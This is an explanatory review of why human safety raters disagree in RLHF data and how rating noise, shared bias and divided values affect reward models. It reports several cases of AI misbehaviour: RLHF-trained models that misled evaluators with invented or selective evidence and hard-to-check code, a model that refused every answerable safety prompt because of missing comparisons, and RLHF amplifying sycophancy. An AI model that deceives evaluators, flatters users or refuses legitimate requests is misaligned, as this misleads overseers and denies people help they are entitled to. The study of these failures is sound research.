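The less consistent half of raters gave lower harm scores, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency. But their measure can also give low consistency scores to raters who make fine distinctions. A rater who gives 10 to a question about self-harm prevention and 95 to a request for methods would count as less consistent than one who gives every request about self-harm a 90. PluriHarms deliberately mixes milder and more serious requests, so the apparent link between inconsistency and leniency may partly reflect closer reading.

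A developer could not easily screen out the less consistent raters in advance. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in consistency, and the raters did not fall into separate consistent and inconsistent groups. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model to test whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve it.

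Developers could measure how often raters contradict themselves by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which would give only a rough estimate for an individual. But 500 randomly chosen repeats, pooled across raters, would give the overall rate to within about four percentage points.

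## Why raters apply the same safety rule differently

Careful raters can understand a safety rule and still disagree about what it requires. They disagree partly because of how developers write the rules and partly because raters differ in what they value, know and have time to check.

### One request, three scores

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, give a simplified scoring rule for requests that a model should refuse. A refusal with a short apology scores 7, each fault, such as judgemental language, costs a point, and a refusal that contains prohibited content scores 1. An invented rule for crime fiction could use the same scale:

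- Help with fiction about crime.
- Start at 7, and deduct up to three points if the answer gives more detail than the story needs.
- Give 1 to any answer that would help someone harm another person or get away with it.

A novelist asks how a doctor would notice that someone is poisoning a character. The model replies that the early signs might look like an ordinary stomach illness. The doctor becomes suspicious when the patient recovers in hospital but falls ill again at home, and a laboratory test confirms the poisoning. Three raters score this answer:

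| Rater | Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dina | The answer is about how a poisoning comes to light, and every detail serves the plot. | 7 |
| Erik | The scene needs the doctor's suspicion, but not the early signs or the test. | 4 |
| Fay | Knowing what doctors mistake for an ordinary illness would help a poisoner get away with it. | 1 |

The raters have all read the rule correctly, but it does not specify how much detail a story needs, or whether "would help" covers slight help to an unlikely poisoner. Razeghi (2026) argues more generally, in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, that a clearly stated principle can still leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly the principle applies and how much weight it deserves against others.

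The average score is 4, the same as if all three raters had given Erik's score. If they had instead compared the answer with a polite refusal, Dina would have chosen the answer and Fay the refusal.

### Gaps in the rule

When instructions don't cover a case, raters fill the gap with their own assumptions. In one OpenAI experiment, raters ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Mu and colleagues cite this as an example of what can happen when instructions are too general, and warn that a model trained on such ratings may become overcautious or judgemental.

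A rater picturing an American user would have had good reason to prefer the hotline number. If all the raters pictured an American user, they would have agreed, so a high agreement rate would not have revealed the problem. The case shows how a gap can affect ratings, but not how often this happens.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google dataset in which 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The raters judged only the chatbot's last reply, which a safety expert also rated. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work out what rules the raters followed. For each rater, they fitted a short list of conditions that predicted an "unsafe" label, such as when the user made a false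 claim and the chatbot changed the subject. They compared these lists with one fitted to the experts' labels.

The comparison revealed two cases that the instructions did not clearly settle. Some raters considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject when a user made an offensive remark, because it had neither refused nor corrected the user. Others objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue. The experts labeled both kinds of reply as safe.

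The fitted conditions only approximate a rater's thinking. In tests on two other datasets, mostly with labels from AI models, they predicted 71% to 91% of the labels.

### Conflicts between rules

Two rules can also apply to the same case but favour different answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of choosing between "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". The principle of being helpful favours the first reply, while that of referring people to experts favours the second.

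To measure how often this happens, they took two public datasets of human comparisons: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 short principles from an earlier project on public input into AI rules, and had GPT-4o judge every pair of answers under each principle separately. GPT-4o could favour either answer or neither. This sorted the pairs into three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
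- Conflict: at least one principle favours each answer.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or gave no guidance. Raters had to choose an answer even when no principle favoured one, so the principles cannot explain those choices.

When principles conflicted, the HH-RLHF raters' choices most often matched the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least often matched those favoring helpfulness, obedience and free speech. Helpfulness probably ranked low because Anthropic had collected this part of the data to reduce harm. No principle won every conflict, which could mean that raters were weighing the details of each case or that they were choosing inconsistently.

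The question that raters answer also affects which principles take priority. PKU-SafeRLHF's raters judged which response was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. Buyl and colleagues used each set of judgements to rank the principles. Compared with the ranking from the overall judgements, the safety ranking reversed the order of 32% of pairs of principles, and the helpfulness ranking reversed 26%.

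Raters also often went against the principles when the principles agreed. They did so in 28.9% of consensus cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF's overall judgements, compared with 50% for random choices. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness, but the figures do not show how often raters broke their instructions, because the 21 principles were not those instructions. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what was harmful. GPT-4o also determined the consensus, so its mistakes count against the raters. When GPT-4o acted as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which Buyl and colleagues acknowledge reflects its agreement with its own judgements.

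### Vague words

Raters who are each consistent can still disagree if they define a word differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that a rule to minimise harm might cover only physical harm, or also harm to feelings and reputation, so one rater may pass every cruel joke about a politician while another flags them all. Oesterling and colleagues note that a ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether a teacher may quote a slur to explain it.

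Vague rules lead to disagreement among AI models as well as people. In a test by He and colleagues, five AI models applied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models gave split verdicts in more than half of the scenarios.

Raters can still disagree widely when specific questions replace the vague word. The DICES raters answered 16 questions about such things as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives their agreement as 0.24 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

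The low figure may partly reflect how DICES combined the answers. A single "yes" to any question made the overall rating "unsafe". A rater who answered "yes" to each question 1% of the time, independently, would rate 15% of conversations unsafe. A rater who did so 2% of the time would rate 28% unsafe. Small differences in how raters understand each question can therefore produce large differences in their overall ratings.

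### Values and background

Raters' backgrounds affect their judgements, sometimes strongly. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation from the DICES dataset in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and 8 were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with only 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence in the United States made Black raters more sensitive to the reference. They chose the example to illustrate a difference, so the gap is probably larger than in a typical conversation.

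They also analysed about 100,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. Race alone did not clearly predict safety ratings after accounting for other characteristics, but combinations of characteristics did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give a rating other than "safe". East Asian women had estimated odds of giving an "unsafe" rating that were 53.5% lower than those of White men. Age also mattered, but the paper's text and figure captions contradict each other on whether older raters were stricter or more lenient.

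Homan and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in ratings different facts could explain:

| Facts included in the analysis | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Race, gender, age, education and round of data collection | 28% |
| The same, with combinations involving race | 30% |
| Which person gave the rating and which conversation it was for | 59% |
| All of these | 60% |

Demographics account for less than the 28% in the first row, because that figure includes the round of data collection. The rounds were associated with the largest differences in ratings, and the last round used different conversations. The individual rater and the conversation together explained about twice that 28%. Adding demographics then made little difference, partly because a person's usual strictness already reflects any effect of their background. About 40% of the variation remained unexplained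 with all the factors included.

Other research also finds that demographics only weakly predict how individual raters judge content. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between raters. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that raters' moral values and rating habits predicted safety labels better than demographics did, but are costly to measure. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, reports that raters' identity matters most for socially sensitive material and often explains little in tasks such as judging whether two words are similar.

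Background can also influence how raters judge cases the rules don't cover. In one DICES conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues found that millennial raters tended to consider this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A rule about how to respond to false claims might have reduced the difference, but the developer would first have had to decide which group was right.

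### Limits of knowledge

Raters who share a standard can still disagree if only some of them notice an error. If an answer supports its conclusion with an invented quotation, a rater who checks the quotation will reject the answer, while one who runs out of time may approve it. If the error is too hard for any of them to find, they will all wrongly approve the answer.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how RLHF affects people's ability to find errors. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each question, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and were shown the model's choice and its argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Ten students had ten minutes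 to decide whether each program was correct, and could run their own tests.

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from people's judgements of similar answers | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
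| Reading, from public votes on chatbot answers | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 31.3% and 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

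The time limits were the same before and after RLHF, so the increase in errors came from the change in the answers. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest available tests, rather than using a reward model fitted to human ratings. This imitated the students in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The models were small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

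*The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the experiment with public votes, in which approval rose by 9.4 points while accuracy fell by 1.8, to support a theory that flawed rewards can cause a model to switch abruptly to a different style of behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research showing that raters in Anthropic's data tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. Flattery is a somewhat different problem, because a rater may notice it and still like the answer.

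Raters may also have different ideas of what the model can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but dangerous if it does not. In their study, changing participants' beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. The same could happen with safety rules. A rater who trusts a chatbot to handle the rest of a difficult conversation may approve of a follow-up question that a more doubtful rater would mark as unsafe.

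### Time, pay and fatigue

Rating safety takes concentration, and the material is often unpleasant. Raters spent a median of 120 seconds on each DICES conversation. At that pace, rating all 350 would take nearly 12 hours, much of it spent reading attempts to provoke a chatbot. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Obvious carelessness therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement in the remaining data, but this kind of check would miss raters who slowed down without paying more attention.

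Pay can change ratings through what it rewards. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators according to accuracy and stated confidence:

| Confidence in the verdict | Payment if right | Payment if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would earn $2 by saying so, but an average of $5 by guessing and claiming to be certain. The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" responses, and they warn that the confidence ratings are not true probabilities. Commercial projects may create similar incentives without intending to. Raters who are paid by the task have a reason to work quickly, and those who could be dismissed for often disagreeing with the company's experts have a reason to guess what the experts would choose.

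There is much less evidence about how fatigue and pay affect ratings. Neither of these studies was designed to test whether judgement worsens during a long session or improves with higher wages. DICES includes a time stamp for every response, so researchers could at least check whether ratings change over a session.

### Error and disagreement about values

How to resolve a disagreement between raters depends on its cause. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and checks when raters misunderstand the task, clearer rules when the wording is ambiguous, and deliberation about whose views to include when values differ. A majority vote treats all three cases alike, so it can correct a careless mistake but can also discard a reasonable minority view or leave an ambiguity in place.

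It is hard to tell from labels alone why raters apply a rule differently. Some DICES raters marked conversations as unsafe when the user had been offensive but the chatbot's reply was harmless. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that these raters had judged the whole conversation and not just the reply. That is likely, but raters who understood the task and thought any friendly reply to abuse was unsafe could have given the same labels. Asking raters for their reasons would help, but it takes time, and people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision.

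Comparing raters with experts does not fully solve this problem. The experts disagreed with the majority of DICES raters on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while in 4% the reverse happened. The experts may have recognised dangers that the raters missed, or been more cautious. Aroyo and colleagues write that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater errors, poor task design and poor material.

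Sometimes several answers are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 questions about local issues. Three people judged each question and could accept any number of answers. For 79% of questions, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer.

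That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would have given the same result for about 80% of questions. Their written reasons are better evidence, because they show that participants accepted different answers on coherent practical or cultural grounds. A rater forced to pick one of two acceptable answers will often disagree with another rater, although neither has made a mistake.

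If a developer's safety rules clearly permit an answer, a rater who marks it down on moral grounds has misapplied them, however reasonable the moral view. But if the rules leave the matter open, the same rating is a judgement about values. Fay would have made an error if she had overlooked the instruction to help with crime fiction, but she had considered it and disagreed with Dina about how much risk was acceptable. Reading the rules more carefully would not settle their disagreement, so the developer has to decide.

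### Longer instructions and the example of the law

Longer instructions work well for gaps that developers know about. One sentence telling raters not to assume that users live in the United States would have fixed the hotline problem. In the poisoning example, the developer could add that information commonly found in published novels does not count as help. Fay might then accept the answer. But if a user asked for the complete method from a well-known thriller, the new sentence would permit an answer that the original rule seems to prohibit.

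Each added rule can conflict with every existing one. Three rules form three pairs, 21 form 210 and 56 form 1,540, although the rules in most pairs will rarely apply to the same request. Buyl and colleagues argue that adding principles would leave fewer cases without guidance but probably create more conflicts. Narrower principles would reduce conflicts but could leave more cases without guidance. Longer instructions also take raters more time to learn, and a rater who spends two minutes on each conversation cannot look up every exception.

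Rewording a rule can sometimes reduce disagreement without making it much longer. He et al. had an AI model interpret rules in 12 ways, based on approaches that judges use, and rewrote five of the rules that caused the most disagreement. For a rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity", a rewrite of similar length reduced average disagreement from 0.413 to 0.033, on a scale where zero means that all the interpretations lead to the same verdict.

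Rewriting a rule can produce agreement by changing what the rule requires. One rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version only prohibits promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe satisfies the new version, but on a literal reading it breaks the old one because it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, He et al. warn that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intention.

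Courts have long had to apply general rules to unexpected cases. He and colleagues describe several ways in which American law limits inconsistency, and rating projects can use rough equivalents:

| Practice in American law | Possible equivalent in rating |
|---|---|
| Agencies turn broad laws into detailed regulations. | Researchers revise the instructions after studying disagreements. |
| Federal law overrides conflicting state law. | The developer sets an order of priority, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. |
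| Courts follow earlier decisions. | Raters consult a collection of decided examples. |
| Courts strike down laws that are too vague. | The developer drops an unclear question, as OpenAI did with "potentially harmful". |
| Higher courts review lower courts' decisions. | A senior rater reviews disputed ratings. |

Examples that have already been decided can show raters how to apply a rule without covering every case in advance. Discussion can also help, as it did when OpenAI's researchers compared summaries, but discussing every comparison would make rating much slower and more expensive.

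Neither legal practice nor better instructions can remove the need for judgement. Lawmakers, as He and colleagues note, sometimes leave wording broad so that a law can adapt to new circumstances. Judges usually explain their decisions in public, and later cases can gradually correct them. Buyl and colleagues point out that raters, by contrast, make huge numbers of small decisions with little scrutiny, and that a trained model can repeat the resulting interpretation in millions of conversations.

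Razeghi recommends recording why one principle took priority over another, as a judge would in a written opinion. The developer of the crime fiction rule could not tell from the scores of 7 and 1 alone that Dina and Fay disagree about what "would help" means. With the raters' reasons, the developer could see the disagreement and clarify the phrase.

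## What inconsistent ratings do to the trained model

A reward model receives the same record, a winner and a loser, whether a rater misclicked, shared a common habit such as favouring long answers, or held different values from the other raters, but the effects on the trained model differ. Random mistakes mostly bring the scores closer together, while shared mistakes can give the wrong answer the highest score. When raters' values differ, the reward model has to merge opinions that no single score can represent. A correction for one of these problems can make another worse.

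### Random mistakes

Suppose raters accidentally choose the wrong answer in a share e of comparisons, whichever answer is better. If a share p of them would choose A when judging carefully, the share of recorded votes for A is

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, but 20% of votes go to the wrong response by mistake. A then gets 74% of the votes, made up of 72% that should go to A and 2% that should go to B. The gap between the scores that the reward model fits falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. As long as the error rate is below 50%, random mistakes pull every preference towards an even split but never past it, so with enough comparisons the responses keep their correct order.

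| Preference when judging carefully | Recorded preference at 20% error | Gap without errors | Gap with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Rating errors shrink the gaps for the strongest preferences the most. At this error rate no gap can exceed 1.39, so a near-unanimous rejection of a dangerous answer looks only slightly stronger than an ordinary preference. The developer could compensate by lowering β only if every gap shrank by the same proportion.

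Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipped labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. The average score gap between winner and loser halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts 19% to 25% for preferences of up to 90%. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few quality checks would detect, but changed how it ranked 11% of the test pairs. The smaller model also relied more on length as more labels were flipped, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

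Wu then had each small reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. A reward model trained with half the labels flipped, which leaves no information in them, picked no better than chance. Its own scores still rose as it chose from more answers, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

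Benchmark results also suggest that moderate random error does limited harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average score on RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of its training pairs had random labels. Fewer than a quarter of the labels were wrong, because a random label is sometimes right by chance. Scores on the benchmark's safety questions stayed fairly high even with much more noise, probably because those questions have clear answers.

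Real mistakes are less evenly spread, since raters are more likely to make them when two answers are close. When Wu reversed the preferences for the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward model could barely tell good answers from bad. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. This is an extreme test, because real raters would get only some of the close pairs wrong.

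### Collecting more ratings

Agreement rates give a rough idea of how common mistakes are. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each rater finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, so a is about 0.84. A majority of three is right with probability

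a³ + 3a²(1 − a) ≈ 0.93

Collecting three ratings per pair instead of one therefore cuts the error rate from 16% to 7%, at three times the cost. Collecting five would cut it to about 3%.

But the 73% would also fit raters who all choose correctly on the same 46% of pairs and guess on the rest. Each rater would then be right 73% of the time. Taking the majority of three raters would triple what the developer pays for ratings without improving accuracy, because a majority of three guesses is no more likely to be right than one guess.

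In OpenAI's summary ratings, taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers all made independent mistakes, agreement should have risen to about 79%. If raters disagreed only because they were guessing on hard pairs, it should not have risen at all. Independence therefore seems a fair approximation for summaries, although this rough check can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers shared.

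Other estimates of the error rate are higher, but harder to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran an automatic check for wrong labels on HH-RLHF and flagged 39% of the samples, but such a check can also flag pairs on which people reasonably disagree. In Wu's study, 50 online participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time.

The same study gives reason to doubt that asking for written reasons catches misclicks. After some choices, the next page showed participants the answer they had rejected, labeled it as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants did not object in 91% of 200 such cases. One person had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

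### Noise-tolerant losses

A developer with one rating per pair can allow for mistakes in the calculation instead. Solving the error formula for the true preference gives

p = (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e)

which turns a recorded 74% back into 90% if e is 20%. A variant of DPO called rDPO builds this correction into the loss:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss as recorded − e × loss with the winner and loser swapped) / (1 − 2e)

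Averaged over random mistakes, this equals the loss on error-free ratings. But the developer has to know the error rate, and a small misjudgement can matter. If the true rate is 20% but the developer assumes 26%, the recorded 74% becomes 100%, and training widens the gap without limit.

Another variant, cDPO, uses label smoothing. It treats each recorded winner as, say, 80% likely to be the better answer, which caps the gap at 1.39 and stops a single mistaken rating from having an ever-growing effect. It does not restore the strong preferences that mistakes have weakened.

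A third approach, in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), uses features such as answer length to learn how likely each pair's label is to be wrong. When the researchers flipped labels according to such features, the method held up well, while ordinary DPO deteriorated quickly. The test suited the method because the mistakes followed a pattern it could learn.

Results on data without added errors are less encouraging. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B language model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Adjusted for answer length, the model's win rate was 40.8% with ordinary DPO, 41.3% with label smoothing and 37.3% with rDPO.

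### Mistakes that raters share

Extra ratings help only if the mistakes tend to cancel out. If 60% of raters miss an invented quotation and choose the wrong answer, a single rater is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and larger majorities are right even less often.

A set of comparisons can also be lopsided even when every rating in it is sound. Mu and colleagues describe how this happened at OpenAI when they added safety training to a model. Their existing comparisons covered only helpfulness and included no unsafe requests. The new prompts included requests the model should refuse, such as one for malware, and requests it should answer, such as classifying or summarising text about something harmful. For each prompt, experienced raters generated four answers, scored them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. Their instructions were to generate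 a diverse set of answers, but did not specify how often the set for an answerable prompt should include a refusal.

Only a third of the answerable prompts had a badly rated refusal. The training set contained about 2,700 prompts of each kind, so it had roughly three times as many good refusals as bad ones. For the other answerable prompts, raters had compared better and worse attempts to help, which provided no evidence that refusing was wrong. The reward model ended up scoring refusals of these requests almost as highly as helpful answers.

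The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but the finished model refused every answerable prompt in the safety evaluation. It also got a "perfect" safety score, because a model that always refuses never produces prohibited content. The other 99% of the data did not prevent these refusals, presumably because it contained few examples of refusing. Mu and colleagues noticed the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished.

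The necessary comparisons were missing, so asking more people to rate the same answers would not have helped. The researchers wrote about 50 refusals by hand. For every answerable prompt, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers with one of these refusals, so that the reward model's training data always included a comparison in which a helpful answer beat a refusal. They didn't need new ratings because the safety rules already determined which answer was better.

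The next model no longer refused everything, but in a human evaluation it still refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. It produced no prohibited content. A model trained only for helpfulness refused about 2% of such requests and produced prohibited content in about 6% of cases. Mu and colleagues preferred to have an AI grader penalise wrongful refusals directly during reinforcement learning.

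Sycophancy can come from a bias that raters share. If 55% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, a larger sample will only confirm that preference. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy flatters 88% of the time. Wu cites a 2026 analysis by Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, which found that RLHF can amplify sycophancy in this way when the comparisons contain this bias.

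Noise-tolerant losses assume that mistakes are random, so they offer little protection when mistakes follow a pattern. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used a 2-billion-parameter model as an unreliable teacher for a 7-billion-parameter one. The small model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems for supervised fine-tuning, and a second version of it then compared the larger model's answers. The small model's mistakes tended to follow patterns, as a person's misunderstandings do.

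| Method | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

The cautious loss slowed the decline, while rDPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that a weak one worked best with correct comparisons. With the small model's comparisons, only a strong penalty prevented harm, but it also kept the larger model from changing enough to unlearn its teacher's mistakes.

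Iterative label refinement, their own method, uses comparisons to improve the examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the larger model's answer wins a comparison with an existing example, it replaces that example. The developer then retrains the model from the start. The method still depends on the comparisons being right more often than wrong. It also beat DPO in a small study with hurried human raters. DPO did improve the model in that study, probably because the comparisons were fairly easy even under time pressure.

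### Divided values and the Borda count

Careful raters can still give the reward model contradictory comparisons if they have different values. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that fitting one score per answer to such comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count. This voting rule gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it.

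Suppose a user asks about a medicine. Answer A gives the dose, B gives the dose with a warning, and C is a refusal. Of 100 raters, 55 rank them A, B, C. The other 45 are more cautious and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dose only | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B: dose with a warning | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C: refusal | 0 | 45 | 45 |

B gets the highest score, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. This happens because the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If A's score is 0, the best fit gives B 0.53 and C −0.99. Under these scores, 63% of raters would choose B over A, but only 45% do. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 gives B 93% of the time.

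B is a reasonable compromise here, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. But the result depends on which answers the developer included. Without C, the refusal, A would beat B by 55 to 45. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their views. If the 55 people who prefer A falsely ranked B below C, A would win with 110 points to C's 100 and B's 90. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters the same incentive to be dishonest that voters have in a Borda election.

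Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so RLHF trains it to mention them less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it, and the wasted time is a loss of 1 point to everyone else. Mentioning the grants would then benefit users by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of them would vote against it.

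Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no rule for ranking answers from comparisons alone always produces the ranking by average benefit. A rule's ranking does match it if the differences between raters behave like random noise of the same kind for every answer. The researchers also warn that counting strength of feeling gives more influence to people with extreme preferences.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often. In a real project, raters see only a few answers to each prompt and the reward model estimates the rest from similar cases, so the result holds only approximately.

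In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, choosing a single winner greatly exaggerated the differences between answers. Answers in the third position won on only 14 of the 107 questions, but most raters accepted them on 73. Raters accepted answers in the second position more often than those in the first (220 times to 212), yet the second position won on 36 questions and the first on 57. Arbitrary tie-breaking rules probably explain much of this reversal.

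### Predicting a spread of judgements

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version outputs an average μ and a spread σ. The loss for a comparison is

loss = −ln Φ((μ(winner) − μ(loser)) / √(σ(winner)² + σ(loser)²))

where Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability using the normal distribution. If raters are divided over an answer, the reward model can fit their choices by giving it a large spread. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

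The researchers tested both on HH-RLHF, where one group of ratings rewards helpfulness and the other harmlessness. They mixed the two groups without labeling which group each rating came from. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
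|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, mixed ratings | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores, which penalises answers that are very good by one standard and terrible by another. Predicting a spread did not help by itself. The spread was also evidence that the data mixed two standards. In the version with μ and σ, differences between answers accounted for 53% of the variation in scores for the mixed ratings, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

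The researchers tested which answers the reward models preferred but did not train a chatbot with those models. Judging answers by the low end is also a decision about values, because it gives people who strongly dislike an answer something close to a veto. That makes sense for bomb-making instructions but could make a chatbot refuse too many questions that a few raters find alarming.

### Weighting raters by reliability

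Another approach is to work out which raters to trust. In RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, each rater has an estimated reliability η, the probability that their label is correct. The label-error formula then applies to each rater separately, with e = 1 − η. The method alternates between two steps:

1. It calculates how likely each label is to be correct. If the model being trained currently gives the recorded winner a probability p of being the better answer, this is w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
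2. It trains the model with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on the opposite label, and moves each rater's reliability towards the average w of their labels.

Suppose the model gives the answer the rater chose a 30% chance of being better. The label gets a weight of 0.79 if the rater's reliability is 0.9, but only 0.39 if it is 0.6. In the second case, training moves towards the answer the rater rejected.

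This can correct obvious errors. One prompt in the training data asked for only a number identifying a text's topic. The response labeled as better gave the right number but added a long series of unrelated examples, some of them wrong. The response labeled as worse gave the number and a brief explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

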